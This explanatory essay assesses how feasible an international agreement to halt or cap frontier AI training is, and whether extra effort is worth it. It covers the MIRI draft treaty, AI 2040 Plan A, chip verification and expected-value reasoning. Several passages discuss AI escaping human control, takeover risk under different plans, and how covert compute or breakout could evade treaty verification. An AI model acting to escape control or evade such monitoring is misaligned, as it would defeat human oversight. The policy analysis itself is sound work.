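# Pursuing an unlikely international agreement on AI: feasibility and what extra effort can change

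## What kind of agreement is meant, and why it is thought unlikely

International agreements on advanced AI are commitments between states about whether, how, or how fast to develop the most capable AI systems. As of October 2026, no treaty limits how capable such a system may be. The case for one starts with the fact that several leading companies, most of them American or Chinese, say they aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. Some researchers think such a system could escape human control and that humanity might not survive it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

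A country that worries about this gains little by stopping alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that wasn't enforced on the rest of the world might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. So people who want to slow down usually want a treaty, though many of them think they won't get one.

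### From a hotline to a halt

"An agreement on AI" can mean very different things. Roughly from least to most demanding:

1. An incident channel, a standing line by which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. It puts no limit on development. The US–China dialogue of 2026 belongs near this end of the range.
2. Shared testing standards. Governments settle on common ways to test a model for dangerous abilities, so that a result from one country means something in another, and each still builds what it likes.
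3. Limits on some uses, such as a joint promise not to turn AI against another country's power grid. States give up an act here and keep the capability.
4. A cap on training scale: nobody trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation.
5. A verified halt. States stop development beyond a stated point and let others check that they have stopped.

A halt agreement is an agreement among states to stop or cap the development of AI beyond a stated capability or training scale. Training caps and verified halts both count, and both depend heavily on verification, the means by which parties check that others comply. Software is hard to check because anyone can copy it. Hardware is easier to check, so nearly every serious halt proposal starts with the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies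 have much of it, and it includes the amount and location of computing resources among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

States needn't jump straight to the end of the list. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft treaty described below, sketches a path that starts with a joint pledge not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials come next, along with periodic disclosure of what each side's systems can do and advance notice of large training runs. Only then do the two governments negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them. (The pledge comes before the channel there, so the order of the list above is not a law of nature.)

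### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its governance team released a full draft treaty in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues published a proceedings version without the appendices in July 2026.

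The draft's central rule limits training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap. People could keep using existing models, but training another model on that scale would break the treaty.

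To enforce the rule, states would move every cluster of AI chips larger than sixteen Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even a hidden cluster this small could break the cap, but very slowly. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would need some 63 million seconds, or two years, to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. At half speed, which is nearer to what real training achieves, the run would take four years.

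Better algorithms would undo these limits. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for five years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start (3⁵ is 243). So the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, based on an estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The MIRI team says it dislikes this restriction but sees no way to avoid it.

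The United States and China would run the arrangement through a council that acts only by consensus, with other powers joining later. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any monitored training run. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military strikes against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

This agreement would require a lot of both countries. The United States would give up its technological lead, a drawback Scher and colleagues acknowledge. China would have to reveal where its chips are. Both governments would have to let in each other's inspectors, police their own scientists and enforce the ban on everyone else, possibly for decades.

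The draft leaves the chips in existence, which creates a risk of breakout, meaning a party's secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit. A state that withdrew could start a large training run quickly. The MIRI team concedes that destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the time to breakout to a decade or more, but the world would then lose the current uses of AI. The team relies on inspection and enforcement instead. It also concedes, in its paper's abstract, that the political will is missing, meaning the readiness of those who can bind a state to accept the burdens of an agreement.

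### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, became known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the race to superintelligence goes badly. Its next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes year by year how a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the text (Hamamoto, 2026), reports that the team puts the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15 percent. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good choices throughout, while everyone else is meant to behave realistically.

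In the sequence Hamamoto sets out, the owners of large data centres and the factories that supply them publicly declare their major purchases and sales of chips in 2029. Each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, while existing models keep running on machines fitted with devices that detect training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other hides no more than about 1 percent of its computing power. Most other countries then join.

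Development restarts slowly in 2030. Under a rule the team calls Total Research Transparency, companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. Only the model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and some other sensitive data stay inside guarded data centres. The two governments set a limit on AI capability and raise it together until 2035, when AI matches top human experts and they pause development again to work on making it trustworthy.

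A supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, argues that openness on this scale gives a company little reason to race for a better algorithm, since rivals will see it at once, and lets outside scientists catch mistakes that a few government auditors would miss. It still looks reckless for an arms control deal, because covert projects could use what is disclosed. The team's very rough guess is that two thirds of algorithmic progress would reach them, against about 14 percent under the most secretive arrangement it considered. The team accepts this risk because it fears bad regulation more than secret laboratories.

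The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, discusses cheating in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He reports that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That decade is the response window, the time others have to act after a breakout before it is too late. To guard against open defection, China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them. Each side would destroy its own machines before letting that happen.

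The two proposals are closer than they look, and the supplement itself compares MIRI's plan to the scenario's halt of about six months in 2029. The teams disagree about how long a halt can last. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so, according to quotations in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, so it wants to use the time to build somewhat better AI and have it help with the safety work. MIRI's team doubts that early systems of that kind would be trustworthy or capable enough to help, and wants to allow for a pause of decades in case the problem is that hard. Someone who expects treaties to last and safety research to be slow has reason to favour MIRI's plan.

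### Why people expect it to fail

Most lists of reasons to doubt an agreement start with rivalry between the US and China. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has a reason to sign Plan A because it is behind, so an enforced tie suits it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this is what sinks the plan, since the concessions that attract Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to make, and a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman's description of the bargaining problem seems right, and better inspection technology does nothing to solve it.

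Money is another reason an agreement is thought unlikely. The AI Futures Project itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which stand to lose the power the race would bring them. The industry is divided, though. In July 2026 a letter from within it called for tools to "pace" development, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

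Plenty of informed people doubt the danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the whole scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence implies anything near omnipotence. On that view, a halt would give up a great deal for very little benefit.

Checking compliance is hard and may get harder. Inspectors can find a data centre the size of a town, but Astral Codex Ten argues that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no deal between parties who distrust each other can work.

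AI progress is also fast compared with diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991. In Plan A's default timeline, where there is no deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030.

The last obstacle is distrust of the institutions that would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues grant that a body that tracks chips and monitors researchers could serve an authoritarian government well, though they think an unchecked race would concentrate power far more. The Plan A team worries most that governments and companies will make poor decisions during the deal.

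### "Unlikely" and "not worth the effort"

From here on, feasibility means the probability that states conclude a stated agreement, bring it into force and keep it going long enough to serve its purpose, by a stated date. We can't judge whether "an AI treaty" is feasible without specifying, for example, a hotline by next year or the MIRI draft by 2035. How long an agreement must last depends on its purpose. An incident channel might justify itself in a single crisis, whereas a halt that collapsed after two years would have failed by MIRI's standard.

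Marginal effort is work, money or political attention beyond what people already spend. The change in probability is how much that effort raises or lowers the chance of agreement, which is separate from the chance itself. Serious domestic regulation is one thing that might change the odds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he half regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, because he now thinks such regulation would make that deal more likely.

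People often confuse how unlikely an agreement is with how little extra effort could change its chances. Suppose two officials both put the chance of a verified halt by 2035 at 5 percent (the numbers are invented). One believes that the main thing missing is a reliable way to inspect chips, and that a research programme would raise the chance to 7 percent. The other believes the two presidents will decide for reasons that no research programme would affect, so the chance will stay at 5 percent however much is spent. So far, only the second official has a reason to refuse to fund the programme. If both also think an incident channel is 95 percent likely because diplomats are already arranging it, neither has much reason to spend the programme's budget on that.

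## Expected value: when a small chance justifies effort

The two officials disagreed about how far a research programme would move the odds. To settle the budget they would also need to know what an agreement is worth, what the programme costs, and what else the money could do. The usual way to combine such things is expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and pick the action with the highest total. For an effort to bring about an agreement, that comes to:

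value of the effort = change in probability × value of the agreement − cost − expected harm

The chance of agreement isn't in the formula and matters only indirectly, because it may affect how much a given effort can change that chance. Even if the total is positive, the effort is justified only if it beats the best other use of the same people and money.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 60 percent without an agreement and 15 percent with one. This is roughly how Daniel Kokotajlo sees Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not on the current path, and that about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe remains even if the plan happens. The agreement would then lower the risk by 45 percentage points. A campaign that raises the chance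 of agreement from 10.0 to 10.1 percent would lower the risk by a thousandth of that, or 0.045 percentage points.

The campaign will almost certainly change nothing, but it has about one chance in 2,200 of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 3.7 million lives saved in expectation.

Suppose the same money could instead pay for safety research that lowers the risk in a world without an agreement from 60 to 59.9 percent. That world is 90 percent likely, so the research cuts the overall risk by 0.09 percentage points, twice as much as the campaign. The research is therefore the better use of the money, even though the campaign would save an expected 3.7 million lives. To match the research, the campaign would have to raise the chance of agreement by 0.2 percentage points.

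The alternatives are real. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists four in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. He argues that each can help a little even if the others go badly. (He also discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic, which bears on the third.)

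The 45-point difference may overstate the agreement's effect. If Washington and Beijing sign a halt, their leaders are probably unusually careful and would have run smaller risks even without it. If their caution alone would have brought the risk down to 40 percent, the agreement accounts for only 25 of the 45 points, and the campaign for 0.025.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during this century, so futures in which humanity survives may still differ greatly in value. So an agreement's value also depends on whether it would concentrate power more or less than a race would.

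### The sceptic's version

Someone who doubts the danger might put the risk at 5 percent without an agreement and 3 percent with one, and expect the campaign to raise the chance of agreement from 1.00 to 1.01 percent. On those numbers, the campaign would reduce the risk by 0.0002 percentage points, 225 times less than in the earlier estimate.

Even this comes to some 16,000 lives saved in expectation, which would justify most campaigns. But the sceptic is unlikely to accept that a halt does no harm, since it would delay new medicines and a good deal of economic growth. If the delay does more harm than a two-percentage-point cut in risk does good, the agreement is harmful overall, and so is making it more likely.

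Extra effort can also make the treaty less likely. A clumsy campaign might turn it into one political party's cause and lower its chance from 10.0 to 9.9 percent. On the original inputs, that raises the risk by 0.045 percentage points. Usually nobody can be sure in advance whether a campaign will help or hurt. If it has a 60 percent chance of adding 0.1 points to the treaty's chance and a 40 percent chance of subtracting 0.1, the expected gain is 0.02 points, a fifth of what the campaigners hoped for, and at even odds the expected gain is zero.

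Even odds of doing good or harm may be realistic. According to a comment under Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, found almost all the interventions he looked into as likely to be net negative as net positive. This is a second-hand remark, not a measurement, but a grantmaker has little reason to play down the field he funds.

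A successful effort can also do harm. Karnofsky takes seriously the worry that safety standards could slow the more careful developers and let careless ones overtake them, though he thinks the careless ones might struggle to attract staff and customers. A treaty that bound only the countries inclined to obey it would have the same flaw on a larger scale.

### If effort works along an S-curve

The 0.1 points used so far were assumed without justification. How much a unit of work raises the probability of an agreement depends on how the two are related, which is often assumed to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. On this curve, extra work adds little when an agreement is very unlikely, most when its probability is near 50%, and little again when it is nearly certain.

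Each unit of work adds a fixed amount to the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance of agreement, so a small unit of work raises p by an amount proportional to p(1−p). The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to the log odds from three starting points. The last column assumes the same 45 points of risk as before.

| Chance before | p(1−p) | Chance after | Fall in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
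| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.10% | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10.94% | 0.42 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.50% | 1.12 points |

If this curve is right, the same work raises the chance of agreement about nine times as much when that chance starts at 10 percent as when it starts at 1 percent, and 25 times as much when it starts at 50 percent. This gives some support to the instinct that unlikely agreements aren't worth the effort. The curve also flattens at the top. At 95 percent, the officials' estimate for the incident channel, the same work adds about half as much as at 10 percent.

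People are rarely sure where on the curve they stand. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent confident in an account of world politics in which the chance of agreement is 1 percent, and gives the other 20 percent to one in which the chance is 30 percent. About 84 percent of the expected benefit of extra effort then comes from the second account, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. That is a reason to prefer work that would be useful if governments turn out to be more willing to agree than they seem.

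### Counting in log odds

Raising the chance of an agreement from 1 to 10 percent takes 2.4 units on the log-odds scale, and raising it from 10 to 50 percent takes 2.2. The two steps take about the same work, but the first gains 9 percentage points and the second gains 40. An effort that starts at 1 percent has to complete the first step to reach the second, even though the first is poor value when judged by its own gain.

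Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made this kind of argument about human survival in 2022. As Jeffrey Ladish summarises it in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the log odds of its survival by aiming at "dying with dignity". On this scale, going from odds of 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 counts for as much as going from 1:2 to 1:1 (33 to 50 percent), so people who think their chances are terrible can still see progress.

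That makes log odds a decent measure of progress but a bad thing to maximise. Suppose the chance of agreement is 10 percent, and a movement can either raise it to 12 percent for sure or take a gamble that leaves it at 30 percent or 0.1 percent with equal probability. The gamble averages 15 percent, so it is better if you want an agreement. But its average log odds are −3.9, against −2.0 for the safe option, so someone maximising log odds would choose the safe option and give up three percentage points.

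Yudkowsky also warned against assuming whatever would make your plan work just because everyone is doomed otherwise. People who do this seldom stop at one assumption. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 percent. Ladish found the talk of dignity demotivating and preferred to talk about "outs", a card-game term for cards still in the deck that would win you a losing game. MIRI later said that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

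### If several things must all go right

An agreement needs political will, verification and enough staying power to last. Suppose these have chances of 25, 50 and 80 percent, each given that the others hold. Multiplied together, they make 10 percent. Now add five points to one of them:

- Political will, from 25 to 30 percent, brings the total to 12 percent.
- Verification, from 50 to 55 percent, brings it to 11 percent.
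- Staying power, from 80 to 85 percent, brings it to 10.6 percent.

Raising the probability of one condition increases the chance of an agreement by that improvement times the product of the other conditions' probabilities. A percentage point therefore adds most when it goes to the least likely condition, which is the reason for the advice to work on the weakest one. That advice holds only if gaining a point takes the same effort for every condition, and the weakest condition may be weak because nobody knows how to improve it.

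If political will stood at 1 percent, the product would be 0.4 percent, and perfect verification would raise it only to 0.8 percent. If political will were zero, work on verification would achieve nothing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, makes the same point about research in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Nearly all the difficulty may lie in one sub-question, in which case progress on the others helps very little. This weakens the official's case for funding chip inspection, because even MIRI's team says the political will is missing.

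She answers that leaders may be unwilling partly because they think the other side would cheat. In that case, better inspection also raises political will, and the simple multiplication understates the value of inspection. She also says that political will can change much faster than inspection technology.

### If a crisis opens the door

A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which governments can adopt a proposal that had no chance before. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an AI crisis serious enough to open one, and a 10 percent chance that governments then reach an agreement. The overall chance of an agreement is then 4 percent. If a tested inspection system and a finished draft agreement raise the second chance from 10 to 15 percent, the overall chance rises to 6 percent. If an agreement would cut the risk by 45 percentage points, the preparation cuts the expected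 risk by 0.9 points, twenty times as much as the campaign in the first example.

This work looks like it is failing until a crisis comes, because no government changes its position before then, and 60 percent of the time no crisis comes. So the lack of visible progress isn't much evidence against doing the work.

The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. If a quarter of the crises come too late for any agreement to help, the gain drops from 2 points to 1.5. If officials could write an equally good draft in the weeks after the shock, the early draft adds nothing, though they couldn't invent and test inspection hardware in that time. A frightened government might also race harder instead of negotiating. Yudkowsky doubts that a scare makes people more careful.

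### When nobody knows how hard it is

Cotton-Barratt's paper is about problems whose difficulty we can't guess even to within a factor of ten, and he suggests that political lobbying may be one of them. In his deliberately crude model, a problem has a fixed difficulty, and spending less than that achieves nothing. If the difficulty lies between a low figure x and a high figure y, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). Each doubling of total spending then adds the same amount to the chance of success but costs twice as much as the previous doubling.

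Suppose campaigners and researchers have spent $100 million on an agreement so far, and there is a 10 percent chance of success by the time the total reaches $10 billion. If each doubling of the total adds the same chance, the first doubling, to $200 million, adds about 1.5 percentage points. The next two increases of that size cost $200 million and $400 million. Starting from $100 million, the 0.1-point increase in the first example would cost a little under $5 million.

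A bad guess about the upper limit matters surprisingly little. If the limit is $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, each percentage point only costs twice as much. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt explains that this is because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the limit, but that the value disappears if the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Failure is evidence that a problem is impossible, so someone who began with even odds that the problem was solvable, and has failed through half the plausible doublings of effort, should now put the chance at one in three.

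He also points out that work not done today usually gets done later, so extra effort mostly brings the solution forward. For nuclear fusion, he estimates that this speed-up yields about $22 of benefit per dollar. A halt agreement has a harder deadline, because it is worth nothing if superintelligence arrives first. Early work on a treaty is therefore more valuable than the fusion estimate would suggest.

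It is unclear how well the rule of equal gains per doubling fits diplomacy. Cotton-Barratt extends the rule to whole fields and mentions lobbying for related policy changes as one, but his evidence comes from other fields, such as drug development, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly steady while spending has grown exponentially. Kwa argues that under this rule, the gains from doubling effort differ by at most a factor of 100 between most problems. His exceptions include unsolvable problems and problems that nobody has a plan for solving.

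A commenter on his post gives another exception. In early 2020, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing towards vaccinating the world against COVID, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have done a lot. A treaty could be similar, because two governments have to agree to it and a campaign that gets halfway to persuading them may achieve nothing.

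### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge benefit. The standard illustration is the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward in return. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected net gain is nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

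The trick works at any odds, because the mugger can always name a bigger prize. Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, some prize is so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than having the good for certain. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes avoiding this by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that rejecting fanaticism has implications that are too hard to accept. For example, those who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their rankings of options depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

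The relevant probability is the chance that your own effort changes the outcome, not the 10 percent chance of agreement, which is far too large for any of this to matter. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that your chance of averting a catastrophe can be minute even when the catastrophe is likely. The same is true of treaties. The campaign in the first example had one chance in 2,200 of changing the outcome. If a thousand people worked on it and shared the credit equally, each had one chance in 2.2 million.

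Gregory Lewis observes in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, so a chance that small isn't necessarily too small to act on. The campaign's chance is well above one in a million, and each worker's share of it is about half of one in a million. Since the director's figure is just the sum of the workers' shares, it would be strange if the director could count the benefit and the staff had to ignore it. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar argument about AI risk as a whole: each person has a low chance of preventing extinction, but it can't follow that nobody should try.

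Efforts with a small chance of success are usually compared to voting. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, notes that hardly anyone objects to voting or campaigning on the grounds that one person is very unlikely to change the result. A commenter in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* answers that voters also keep democracy going, whoever wins, so a vote's value doesn't depend on its chance of deciding the election. That's fair, but plenty of people campaign because they want their side to win, and they aren't considered fanatics for it.

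The comparison with elections is limited because there is no similar record for treaties on superintelligence. Elections happen often and officials count the votes, so a statistician can estimate how often one vote would decide the result. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of very unlikely outcomes, and that this sometimes justifies rounding it down to zero. This seems a better objection than that the probability is small. Nobody can tell a 10.0 percent chance of agreement from a 10.1 percent chance. It may be possible to judge whether everyone's combined work raises the chance from 10 to 12 percent, and then divide that increase by the number of people, but the result is only as good as the first judgement.

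A long shot also differs from a fantasy. In the unpublished *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek contrasts the magician with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Snow there is very unlikely, but unlike magic, it wouldn't overturn anyone's understanding of how the world works. Kaczmarek thinks a rational person may ignore the magician but has to take the warlord's offer seriously. A treaty between rivals is a long shot of the same kind as the snow. Some readers may think superintelligence wiping out humanity is as far-fetched as magic, and they should object to the 60 percent, because that is where they disagree with the campaigners.

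The example counted only people alive today. If it also counted trillions of future people, almost any project with a nonzero chance of success would look compelling. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this weakness with a version of Pascal's mugging based on plausible facts about the long-term future. An argument for a treaty is weak if it works only when those future people are counted.

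### The number nobody has

The expected-value calculation requires a separate estimate of how much a campaign changes the probability of an agreement, and the result is proportional to that estimate. If the true effect lies anywhere between −0.1 and +1 percentage points, the campaign could do anything from adding 0.045 points of risk to removing 0.45 points. Better estimates of the danger from AI wouldn't narrow that range much, and they couldn't show whether the campaign raises or lowers the risk.

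Optimistic estimates also need to be discounted. Anyone who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the more speculative a project is, the further it will predictably fall short of its estimate. Work on a treaty is among the most speculative kinds of policy work, so estimates of its value need a larger discount than most.

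A funder can still use the formula to work out how much the money would have to raise the chance of agreement to justify spending it on the treaty. If the alternative is the safety research from the first example, the money should go to the treaty only if it would raise that chance from 10 percent to more than 10.2 percent. Whether it would depends on what influences governments, and there is some evidence on that.

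## Strategic arguments for and against trying

Whether a campaign can raise the chance of an agreement by 0.2 points depends on what the campaigners do. Some would ask governments for a full halt now, some would write plans and wait for a crisis, and some think most of the effort should go elsewhere.

### Ask for the halt itself

MIRI openly asks for a halt because it believes nothing less would be enough, so it would consider a campaign that won only a smaller measure a failure. The approach also depends on a guess that if every expert who privately wants a halt asks instead for a reporting rule, because that might pass, officials will never learn that anyone thinks a halt is necessary, and the political will for one will never form. For this reason, some supporters of a shutdown want researchers who think it unattainable to say publicly that they would choose one if they could.

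Working up to a halt slowly is also risky, because if a campaign takes fifteen years to reach its real demand, inspectors may no longer be able to enforce it. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and lists the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms among the likely causes.

One objection to demanding a halt is that asking for too much loses allies. Many of the industry figures who signed the July 2026 letter want the option to pause rather than an actual pause, and they may abandon a campaign that insists on pausing. But MIRI is more flexible in practice than its demand suggests. Its guide to the draft treaty starts with a pledge not to attack critical infrastructure. Advocates can make a halt their goal and still accept smaller agreements on the way, which seems more defensible than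 holding out for everything at once.

### Have a plan ready for the crisis

The economist Milton Friedman (not the Friedman who criticised Plan A) argued that governments make big changes only in a crisis, and then choose from proposals that others have already worked out. He thought economists should therefore keep developing policies that no government would yet adopt. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies this argument to Plan A and tells the plan's opponents to think hard about what they expect the government to do instead once the crisis is obvious.

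The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in Washington about health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. A proposal can then pass if someone brings the three streams together before the window closes. Specialists spend years beforehand getting officials used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening up". So a draft prepared in advance can succeed only if officials have already heard of it and someone with access pushes it at the right moment.

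Kingdon studied a single government, but a halt agreement needs policy windows to open in both Washington and Beijing at about the same time. One event may not open both. If an American model caused a disaster in the United States, the Chinese government might see it as an American problem.

A crisis can also help the people who want to race. Alexander predicted in 2025 that hacking would be the first AI ability to frighten governments, and that this would hurt the people who want a pause, because no country would let a rival get ahead in automated hacking. Those who want to race have plans ready too, which makes it more important to have a treaty ready, since otherwise theirs may be the only plan available.

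Preparation probably helps most with the details of an agreement. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the arms control deal at the centre of Plan A "an old and simple idea" and describes the team's addition as an attempt to work out how to implement it. A frightened president could think of phoning Beijing unprompted, but would need help deciding what to propose about the chips.

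### Start talking before the rules are settled

A common objection is that nobody knows what an AI treaty should contain, such as which chips to track or how to measure a dangerous ability. Some advocates answer that negotiators rarely know these details at the start. In trade talks, governments first agree that they want more trade and then learn which industries the other side won't expose to competition. On this view, it is premature to say that China or the United States would never sign, because neither has had to state its terms.

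Starting with a complete plan may even be a mistake. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, a complete plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. From 1963 onwards, governments dealt with nuclear weapons one issue at a time.

That approach requires the parties to share a goal. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement without settling what it was for. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger supply chains or more money for health systems. The text they adopted in 2025 leaves each government in charge of its own health policy. Advocates of an AI treaty think they have a clearer goal, preventing anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, but they would still have to persuade two governments to adopt that goal.

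Another worry is that a country that is behind could use the talks to catch up. This is a problem only if the leading country slows down during the talks, which it doesn't have to do. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles throughout their first arms talks.

### Few people need to agree

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions why coordinating a pause on AI would be so hard. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI endangers humanity, and all of them are building it. Grace thinks that if the four decided together to pause, they could probably persuade the other people they need and work out how to police the agreement. One of those people is China's leader, and she asks whether the obstacle is that they couldn't contact him or that they have nothing he wants. The post is partly a provocation, but it is fair to point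 out that talk of an arms race makes the choices of a few people who could meet seem beyond anyone's control.

Still, an agreement that needs only four people may be hard to reach. Each of the four answers to investors, and none can bind a state. A pause among their companies would leave out Meta and every Chinese developer, and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back products. Grace's argument is a good answer to the claim that half the world must change its mind first, but it is weaker if these four are unwilling. It is at least a reason to try the easy experiment of getting them in a room and asking each what he would need from the others.

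### Work on plans that need less political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they require, with Plan A requiring the most.

| Plan | Who has to cooperate | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
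| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Next to nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He still concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

These figures can also support work on a treaty. Every percentage point of probability shifted from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. But few efforts could move the world that far. A handful of people inside a company might move it from Plan D to Plan C without persuading any president, so work on the lower plans may reduce risk more per hour.

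One weakness of this advice is that Plan C depends on the leading company being several months ahead, so that it can use that time for safety work. Protecting that lead means racing, which makes an agreement harder. The advice also treats political will as something to adapt to, while treaty campaigners are trying to change it. Greenblatt would, however, work on raising political will if the world is in Plan E, and he co-wrote *AI 2040*. He can think an international deal is the best outcome and still think most people should work on something else.

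### Carlsmith's case for restraint, and his doubts

Joe Carlsmith's March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats both sides most fully. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but he writes in a personal capacity.

He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that if there are realistic futures in which humanity survives only by slowing down, anyone who rules out slowing down plans to die in those futures. At a minimum, he wants governments to build the capacity to slow AI development if the evidence of danger grows stronger.

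He then asks how long a delay would be worth it if the world could manage one perfectly. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Humanity also faces other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which he puts at roughly 0.1 percent a year. If superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worth it for people now alive only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of more than about 0.1 points is enough to improve humanity's chance of survival.

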